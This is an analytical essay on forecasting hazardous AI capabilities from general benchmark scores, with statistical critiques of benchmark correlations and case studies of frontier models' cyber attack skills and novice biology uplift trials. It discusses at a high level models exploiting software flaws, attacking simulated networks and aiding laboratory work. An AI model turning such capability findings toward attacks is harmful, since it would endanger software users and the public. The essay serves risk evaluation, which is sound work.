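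In practice, repeated attempts are not fully independent. In Kelly and colleagues' results, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Repeating those questions would not help, but rephrasing them often would, since the best models solved at least one version in almost every set. When a hazardous task is easy to retry, an evaluator should check whether a model ever succeeds across several attempts and wordings, because its average score will underestimate the danger.

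## Does the shared dimension reflect one ability or a shared trend?

Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among language models than among people. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73. Using newer data from a public leaderboard in July 2026, Zhu (2026, *One Capability or Many?*) found a slightly higher average rank correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks, and every pair was positively correlated.

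Whether a general score predicts an untested hazardous skill depends on what causes these correlations. If the cause is a single ability, as the "deep" view holds, a model with a high score should be good at almost any skill that takes thought. If the tests instead share many separate abilities, such as following a long instruction or keeping a plan in order, the score would predict only skills that use the same abilities. Newer and larger models may also be better at everything for unrelated reasons, in which case the score would mostly reflect how recent and how large a model is. That would help an evaluator compare this year's model with last year's, but not two models from the same month.

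### A general factor without a general ability

Shalizi's essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) argues that a strong first factor is not evidence of one ability. If all the correlations in a table are positive, it follows mathematically that every test has a positive loading on the leading factor. Finding that factor therefore adds nothing to what the correlations already showed. The factor need not account for much of the variance, but it usually does. Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no real causes behind them, and repeated this a thousand times. On average, one factor described 47 percent of the variance, more than the figure of about 40 percent that Deary and colleagues report for people.

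The same is true of cars. Shalizi reduced ten measurements of different car models to two dimensions, and the first was roughly the car's size. Bigger cars have larger engines, cost more, seat more people and get fewer miles per gallon. Size summarises a car well, but widening a car doesn't make its engine more powerful.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had gone further in the 1910s and showed that many independent causes can look exactly like one. Shalizi's version of his model has eleven tests and 2,766 abilities, all unrelated to each other. Each test uses a random selection from a shared pool of 500 abilities, plus some abilities of its own. A person's score on a test is the sum of the abilities it uses, plus a little noise. When Shalizi simulated 1,000 people, a single factor described 48 percent of the variance in their scores, and a standard statistical check found no sign that more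 factors were needed.

When all the abilities vary equally, the correlation between two tests in such a model (ignoring noise) is

abilities in common / √(abilities in test A × abilities in test B)

Suppose two tests each draw on 100 of the 500 abilities and on nothing else. They will share about 20, so they correlate at 20/100 = 0.2. If each draws on 365, they share about 266 and correlate at 0.73. Thomson's theory can therefore explain correlations as high as those between benchmarks, but only if each benchmark draws on nearly three quarters of the abilities.

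With that much overlap, whether there is one ability or hundreds matters less in practice. A new skill that draws on the pool as widely as the benchmarks do will correlate with the general score either way. The exceptions are skills that depend on abilities that few other tasks use. For example, if growing a certain virus depends on a dozen tricks that no benchmark tests, a high general score is weak evidence that a model knows them.

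Shalizi does not present the simulation as a realistic model of the mind, and he points out that real intelligence tests fail the one-factor check that the simulated scores passed. A single ability may still exist, but his argument shows that a large first factor can't settle the question, so researchers need other evidence.

### How a trend produces correlations

Some benchmarks cover models released over many years. METR's time-horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI notes that models so far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

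A shared trend can link unrelated skills in the same way as developers' budgets. Suppose again that mathematics and coding have nothing in common, but scores in both rise by 20 points a year. Models released on the same day differ by a standard deviation of 10 points in each subject. If developers release models evenly over four years, the trend adds a variance of 20² × 4² / 12 ≈ 533 to both scores, and the correlation between the subjects is

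533 / (533 + 10²) ≈ 0.84

Among models from a single six-month period, the trend adds a variance of only about 8, and the correlation is 0.08. An evaluator who saw only the four-year correlation would think that performance in mathematics predicts performance in coding very well.

Differences in model size can have the same effect. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, so size accounts for roughly a third of the variation in that factor between models. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts on 19 reasoning tasks, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some, but not most, of the correlation, at least in those models.

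Part of the trend may come from better preparation for the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied models trained on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks. After they adjusted for this training, old and new models followed the same scaling law. A benchmark can therefore exaggerate progress even if none of its questions have leaked.

### Krakauer's test of the trend

Krakauer tried to separate the trend from the rest of the shared dimension. The study covers 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with scores mostly reported by the models' developers. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stopped reporting the older ones. Krakauer says 42 percent of the scores are available, but the paper's count of 246 out of 546 is 45 percent.

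Eight of the benchmarks have enough models in common to compare. All 28 correlations between them are positive, averaging 0.82. For the main analysis, Krakauer used the 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming exercises) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first principal component explained 90 percent of the variance.

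Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only the residuals, or how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date accounted for from 47 percent of the variance in scores (on GSM8K) to 72 percent (on GPQA Diamond). All ten correlations between the residuals were positive, with an average of 0.71, though the residuals should be unrelated if the trend were the whole explanation. The first component still explained 77 percent of the variance. It had explained 90 percent in the original scores, which for five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.88, so removing the trend lowered the average correlation by less than a fifth.

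This is good evidence against a pure trend in time, but it doesn't establish a single ability. Developers often release a large and a small model together, and the large one usually does better on nearly everything, so differences in size remain in the residuals. The adjustment can also remove too much. As Zhu points out, newer models really are more capable, and if one ability has been improving all along, subtracting the trend removes part of that ability.

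Zhu made a similar adjustment with more models. The data include 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Release date explained about half the variance in the first factor. Adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. One factor still passed parallel analysis, the comparison with random numbers.

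Zhu's predictions are more informative. For four benchmarks of professional and tool-using work, release timing and scale predicted 46 percent of the variance in scores held out from the fit, while the average of a model's other scores predicted 77 percent. If scores only reflected a model's release date and size, the other scores could hardly have predicted so much more. Some of the gain may come from the other professional benchmarks, which stayed in the average.

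### Did the general dimension weaken?

Krakauer also analysed four of the benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond, within separate periods.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline from 92 percent to specialisation. In the second period, developers all improved their models in much the same way, with larger networks and more data. Later they added long reasoning, tools and extra training for code, so models began to differ in their strengths.

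The last figure can't support this. If four models took four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still explain a little over 60 percent of the variance on average, because so few models can differ in only a few independent ways. With three models it would explain about 72 percent, which is also not far below the first figure in the table. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models for a significance test.

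The drop between the two middle periods is larger when all five benchmarks are included, from 92 to 77 percent, with seven models in each period. Krakauer considers it real, because a trend has little time to affect scores within six months. But seven models are very few. A single correlation of 0.71 from seven models has a 95 percent interval from about −0.1 to 0.95, and averaging ten correlations reduces the uncertainty less than usual when they all come from the same seven models.

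The drop could also come from range restriction, because average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between these periods and left models less room to differ on the easier benchmarks.

In both middle periods, the first component was far stronger than in shuffled data, which shows that a general dimension exists among models of nearly the same date. Krakauer calls this the strongest evidence against a purely statistical explanation, and it is more convincing than the claim that the dimension has since weakened.

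### What remains below the general dimension

If one ability explained everything the benchmarks share, subtracting it should leave only unrelated noise. Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as trade-offs, in which a model that gains in one skill tends to lose in another once general ability is removed.

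But the subtraction itself makes the average negative. The first component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so after the subtraction each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. If one is high, the others must be low to balance it. For k tests with equal weights and equally large remainders, the average correlation has to be

−1 / (k − 1)

which is −0.25 for five tests. Krakauer's average is almost exactly that, so it is no evidence of a trade-off.

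The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks may still be informative. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59 and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. Krakauer describes the first pair as reasoning and the second as carrying out procedures. But the pairs also differ in difficulty. Models did well on school mathematics and short programming exercises before they did well on competition mathematics and graduate science, and benchmarks whose scores level off at the same time tend to leave similar remainders. Difficulty would also explain why the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, fell into different groups.

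The pattern was only partly stable. Between the two middle periods, the remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the one between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond barely changed (−0.74 and −0.77). Parallel analysis didn't support a second component in any period or set of benchmarks that Krakauer could test. Without larger samples, evaluators shouldn't use these groups to choose a proxy test.

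### Why close rivals are hard to rank

A new frontier model usually competes with other recent, strong models, which vary much less than the full set of models used to calculate a published correlation. Range restriction therefore weakens the correlation among them, as it did among the Columbia students.

Suppose the frontier models have only 0.3 times the full spread on the proxy test. By the range-restriction formula, a correlation of 0.73 becomes

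0.73 × 0.3 / √(1 − 0.73² + 0.73² × 0.3²) ≈ 0.31

and a correlation of 0.90 becomes about 0.53. For scores that follow a bell curve, each correlation also gives the chance that the better of two models on the proxy test is the better one on the target skill.

| Spread compared with all models | Correlation, if 0.73 among all models | Chance of the right order | Correlation, if 0.90 among all models | Chance of the right order |
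|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.73 | 76% | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half | 0.47 | 66% | 0.72 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.53 | 68% |

At a correlation of 0.31, the proxy test gives the right order only slightly more often than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.90 to 0.72, about the same drop as between Krakauer's two middle periods.

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and even scatter, and benchmark scores near the floor and the ceiling violate both assumptions. The formula also concerns only the order of models within the group. The typical error in predicting a model's score stays the same, but it is now larger relative to the differences between models in the group. An evaluator can still use the prediction to estimate a model's rough level, but it gives little help in deciding which of two leading models is more dangerous.

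Results from real benchmarks roughly match what the formula suggests. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks and found that they agreed less about models of neighbouring rank than about models chosen at random. They almost never agreed on the top three. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) includes a benchmark on which accuracy correlated at only 0.21 with estimated capability within a narrow range of models. It also finds that benchmarks provide the least information about the models at the top of their range.

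Pooling many scores orders systems more accurately than using a single proxy, but it still makes errors. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) examined 44 recent systems and found that their scores on other benchmarks put 83 percent of pairs in the right order. The table gives 76 percent for a single proxy with a correlation of 0.73.

A frontier model also lies at or beyond the edge of the data. Suppose an evaluator fits a straight line to 20 older models, and the new one scores 2.5 standard deviations above their average on the proxy. Even if the true relationship is linear, the typical prediction error is about 17 percent larger than the scatter around the line, because a small error in the slope matters more far from the average. The greater risk is that the relationship stops being linear beyond the range of the older models, since the evaluator can't tell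 from their data whether the skill levels off or improves faster there.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could give an unusual, uncontaminated test to 30 models released in the same few months. If models have one general ability, scores on this test should correlate with their general scores about as strongly as familiar benchmarks do. If tests instead draw on overlapping sets of separate abilities, the correlation should rise or fall as the researchers change what the test requires. If the shared dimension reflects only a trend over time, the correlation should be close to zero.

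If researchers compare only strong models, the narrow range of scores will weaken the correlation whatever its cause. If they also include weak models, size may produce the correlation, because the weak models will mostly be smaller. Researchers could try to match models on size and training computation, but leading developers rarely publish either. It is therefore better to change the models' training and measure how the correlations change.

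In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same extra training on practice examples for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the extra training, average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means two benchmarks ordered an average of 88 percent of model pairs the same way, up from 76 percent. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance rose from 70 to 86 percent.

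Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from uneven preparation rather than lasting differences in what models can learn. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that agreement improved similarly with a method that needs no training examples. This suggests that some models mainly lacked familiarity with the type of task.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted web pages and papers from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. This measure contains no test questions, but for base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, its ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after practice (τ = 0.78).

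These results favour one broad dimension of potential, but they don't show that it is a single ability. Models' scores on this dimension rise with the computation used in pretraining, and the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the wide range of sizes contributes to the correlations between skills. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of problems such as too many models failing to improve with practice. Separate abilities would be most likely to appear in skills that are hard to improve with practice.

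The distinction between potential and present skill matters most for models with public weights. Such a model may do badly on a hazardous test because it has never practised that kind of task, and a user with suitable examples could train it further. Its general level is then a better guide to what it could do after more training than to what it can do at release. However, the practice sets in this experiment had at least 1,000 examples each. Someone training a model for a rare and dangerous skill might struggle to find that many, and a model that had never seen the subject would also have to learn the facts.

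## Cybersecurity: did general progress predict attack skill?

Cybersecurity offers the best public check on these predictions because evaluators can test attack skill directly, on simulated networks, without harming anyone. Evaluators have run many models on the same tests, so researchers can compare the attack skill predicted from a model's general score with its measured skill.

An evaluator can predict a new model's attack skill from its release date, by extending the trend in earlier models' cyber scores, or from its general score. One prediction can be wrong when the other is right. For example, an unusually strong model's attack skill will be above the trend for its release date, but it may match the prediction from its general score.

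The main test case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic thought the model's attack skills made it too dangerous for general release, so it gave access only to selected partners, who used the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

### What the tests measure

An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a weakness in software, and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Some tests require both skills and others only one.

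The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve something hidden there. Before April 2025, no model could complete the challenges AISI rates as expert level. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

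AISI also builds simulated networks that take many steps to attack. One imitates a company's network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI later tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This version was also the first to complete an attack on a second network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

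Neither network had active defenders. The model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. It can evidently attack small, poorly protected networks, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### A trend that broke

AISI also measures time horizons, as METR does for software, but on cyber tasks and at an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The time horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

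AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, then exceeded both trends. AISI had put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 16 minutes. At the faster growth rate, the time horizon would have reached about 40 minutes by April. That forecast would have been far too low, because Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to show how far the model exceeded the trends, and AISI does not know whether a faster trend has begun.

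That failure came from extrapolating from dates, so it is weak evidence about general scores. AISI notes that METR's software results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to the figure AISI found for cyber tasks before Mythos Preview. A single ability underlying both skills would make them grow at similar rates, but so could rising budgets for both.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured the break with more tests. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score, the Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch's general index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

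A month earlier, the essay *How good is Mythos?* had pooled the cyber results then available and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead, a slightly smaller lead than GPT-5.5's. The estimates probably differ because some of the early results came from the weaker checkpoint, and because scores on several tests were too close to the maximum to show a lead. Harder tests of exploit development came out before Epoch AI did its analysis. Estimates of how far a model has jumped can therefore change a lot within weeks.

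### Did cyber skill jump further than general capability?

Epoch AI's public list of general scores does not include Mythos Preview, so the model's general score has to be estimated. *How good is Mythos?* estimated it in three ways from published results and got scores between 160.4 and 161.5, or one to two months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's later trend line stood at 159.6 that week, with a 90 percent interval from 156.7 to 164.2 for a new leading model, so the estimates are well within the normal range.

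Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks. On that version, Mythos Preview is five to seven months ahead of trend, according to the essay. But the trend line includes only Anthropic's models, which had been behind the leaders. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, it scored 155.0 on the public index, while the trend across all developers was 157.1. Nearly two months of Mythos Preview's lead may therefore have been Anthropic catching up with other developers.

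The following table shows how far each model is from the trend, measured in months of progress. The general figure for GPT-5.5 comes from comparing its public score of 158.7 with the trend's value on its release date.

| Model | Cyber skill | General capability, public index | General capability, Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 ahead | 1 to 2 ahead | 5 to 7 ahead |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 ahead | 1 behind | no figure |

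On the public index, then, Mythos Preview's cyber jump exceeded its general one by about five months. The uncertainty is large. The essay gives a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months for its higher general estimate of two months. If that is a 90 percent interval like Epoch AI's, and the two errors are independent, the lower end of the interval for the gap is

(7 − 2) − √((7 − 3)² + (4.5 − 2)²) ≈ 0.3 months

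and the upper end is about 11 months. GPT-5.5 also did better in cyber than in general, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the two comparisons share the same trend lines.

The general estimate could also be too low for the same reason as the first cyber estimate. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few can measure the model's level precisely. The public general score most likely underestimated the model's attack skill by a few months of progress, though possibly by almost nothing.

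### A test that follows the general score

CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the testing company Irregular, allows a more direct comparison because several developers have reported their models' results on it. It requires a model to carry out a multi-stage attack from start to finish. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the developers' results are comparable. The table below combines these results with Epoch AI's general scores and adds a later result for GPT-5.6 Sol from Irregular. For Mythos 5, it uses the general score of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on the same day.

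| Model | Release | General score (ECI) | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 17% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 37% |

The cyber results closely follow the general scores but not the release dates. Muse Spark came out a day after Mythos Preview and completed nothing. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out later and did worse than Mythos Preview. A shared trend over time can't explain this pattern, though differences in model size might.

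The general score also predicts the results fairly well. If we fit the S-shaped curve to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol alone, it predicts 27 percent for the Mythos model with a general score of 161 and 33 percent for the one at 162.5. They actually scored 29 and 37 percent. The curve is less accurate at the bottom, where it predicts 7 or 8 percent for the two models that scored zero. The benchmark has only ten scenarios, and nobody could have used this curve to forecast Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out later. Still, an evaluator with the general scores and these two direct results could have estimated the Mythos models' skill at long attacks quite accurately.

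### A skill that nobody trained for

The "deep" view predicts that a model can gain a hazardous skill without being trained for it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its cybersecurity skills, which followed from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI also sees attack skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that a forthcoming model had made significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity.

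These statements are good evidence against the strictest version of the contingent view, in which each skill needs its own training, but weaker evidence for a single ability. Code and autonomy are narrower than what a general index measures, and Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements make the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Other scores suggest that coding tracked attack skill more closely than the general average did. *How good is Mythos?* put Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software work, but only 1.2 months ahead on a set of hard academic questions and on trend at operating a computer. The essay warns that the model may have memorised some of the SWE-bench Pro solutions. If the coding lead is real, coding scores would have predicted the cyber result more closely than the general index. Ho and colleagues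 found the opposite for METR's software tasks, which the general score predicted better than a software benchmark did.

The cause of the jump is also disputed. Anthropic attributes the model's general gains to advances by human researchers, which it does not describe publicly. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi attributes them to the model's larger size, because Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, fell almost exactly on Anthropic's earlier trend. Either cause could have raised many skills at once.

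Specialised training can raise attack skill too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports the security company Armadin's claim that its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through additional training and human expertise. A general score for the underlying model would not reflect that work, so an evaluator can use it to estimate what an ordinary model can do, but not what the model could do after specialists had developed it further.

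### Exploiting known flaws

Even within cybersecurity, models can be good at one skill and bad at another. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox and succeeded twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

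A single general ability could produce such a leap, but only if success rose steeply with the general score. If the success rate rose from 1 to 70 percent as the general score rose from 155 to 161, the S-shaped curve relating them would have to be about five times as steep as the one for CyScenarioBench. On such a curve, one month of ordinary progress takes a model from 25 percent to about 50. The leap is therefore compatible with the deep view, but no evaluator could have predicted it from general scores, because every earlier model's success rate was near zero.

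The test's design helps explain why the increase was so steep. Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, so the attempts were close to one task repeated many times, and a model that could do the task would succeed nearly every time. The 181 successes therefore show much less breadth than 181 different exploits would. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In total, it could use four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably.

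In another, broader internal test, Carlini and colleagues ran models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and a smaller Claude model each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control of the program, in ten cases. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's ability a step-change, and Epoch AI also found a large advance in this skill in an independent analysis.

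When a test uses old vulnerabilities, a model may remember the solutions from its training data. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a later OpenAI model's score on one benchmark fell from 100 to 39 percent after the benchmark's makers rebuilt it without historical vulnerabilities. The new vulnerabilities may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

### Finding new flaws

A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, so finding one is convincing evidence of some skill. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Epoch AI found that, after the model's release, the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and by 262 percent in May.

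It is less clear that Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws than earlier models. Anthropic's programme for partners came with up to $100 million in credits, and more searching finds more flaws even if the model is no better. Suppose an older model finds a particular flaw in one run out of 1,000 on average. It then has a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw in 100 runs and a 63 percent chance in 1,000. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. Separating skill from spending would require giving an older model the same budget on the same code.

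Tests on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provide some counter-evidence. Its developers had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. But the result may partly reflect how few flaws remained for even a much better model to find.

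The startup AISLE also claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. This is weaker evidence than finding the flaws in an open search would be, because a flaw is easier to recognise when someone has already pointed the model to the right piece of code.

Comparisons on the same tests suggest a real but smaller advance. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when the models could also read the source code. However, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost. Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a similar point about a smaller and cheaper model, though that model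 needs more help from its user.

Mythos Preview may be most useful in practice after someone finds a suspected flaw. It is good at writing exploits, so it can check whether the flaw is real, and its users spend less time on false alarms. The Cyber-ECI consists mostly of exploit tests, so the model's seven-month lead on it does not show that the model is seven months ahead in finding flaws.

### The models of autumn 2026

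In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cyber skill level it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that a suitably equipped model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out this level, basing that judgement on direct tests and expert assessments rather than on a general score.

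Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges that use current software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Astra also found and exploited several unknown flaws that Sol had missed, and its successful runs would have cost substantially less at the same price per token. Higher spending therefore doesn't explain the difference, so the comparison is better evidence of progress in finding flaws than the wave of disclosures in spring. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

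Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the models did not follow the predicted order.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. An evaluator who saw Sol fail 86 percent of the easy challenges might have underestimated it by assuming that it would almost never solve a hard one.

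Astra scored 59 percent on CyScenarioBench, which corresponds to a general score of about 168 on the curve fitted earlier. Extending Epoch AI's trend from models released up to June gives a general score of 165.3 for early September, with a 90 percent interval from 162.0 to 170.8. A general score above the trend but within that interval would therefore be enough to account for Astra's result.

Anthropic's newer general-purpose models don't always match its older models in attack skill. Mythos 5.1 at least matches Mythos 5 on Anthropic's cyber tests and substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5, which came out after Mythos 5, on almost all of them.

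In Irregular's smaller, well-defined challenges, Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 for Sol, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85. But on evasion, which an attacker needs against an active defence, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51. An evaluator who inferred evasion skill from the other cyber scores would have expected clear progress, and would not have discovered the mistake by testing the models on AISI's undefended networks.

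## Biology: what strong written scores say about laboratory work

A model can attack a simulated network on its own, but laboratory biology usually needs a person's hands. An evaluator therefore has to distinguish the model's own skill, a user's success with the model's help, and the risk that someone actually causes harm. The best models score far above virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is evidence of the models' own skill. These scores don't show whether a beginner can use that skill, which researchers have studied both at a computer and at the laboratory bench. Participants in the two largest studies used much the same models, all from 2025, so better models can't explain the large difference in results.

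### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the web. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long task, either with or without models. The longest allowed up to 13 hours.

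The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Strictly, that figure is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Novices without models were right about 5 percent of the time, so their odds were 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of

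0.219 / (1 + 0.219) ≈ 18 percent

This fits the reported accuracy of just over 17 percent, so accuracy rose about three and a half times. That is still a large gain, although the novices with models got more than four in five answers wrong.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 percent with models and 5 percent without, while experts scored 22 percent. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41 percent and experts 31 percent. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which novices with models scored 25 percent and experts 33 percent. The comparison may slightly favor the novices, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

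Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 percent, so novices who copied the models' answers would have roughly doubled their score. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. So even when the whole task is answering questions, a model's score can overestimate what a person achieves with it. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, novices with models scored 28 percent, higher than the best model alone, which scored 21 percent.

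On one long virology problem, novices scored 53 percent with the models and 58 percent without them. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the subject, so they only had to interpret it. Part of the gain on other tasks may therefore come from finding the right information quickly. An incomplete prompt and some refusals also affected this task, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### Novices at the bench

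In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly divided 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. In one, 77 people could use the web and leading models with their safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the web, with AI tools blocked.

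Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each over eight weeks. They received safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. There were five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- joining pieces of DNA
- producing a laboratory virus that is not known to cause disease
- measuring an amount of genetic material

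The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the people with models (5.2 percent) and five of those without (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95 percent interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial found no clear effect in either direction.

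Models seem to have helped people grow cells. In the model group, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the web group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059, threshold 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger, at 79.7 percent compared with 62.5 percent, and statistically significant (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Because the trial compared several tasks and counted participants in two ways, one result with a P value like these could be due to chance, but the faster progress makes a real effect more likely.

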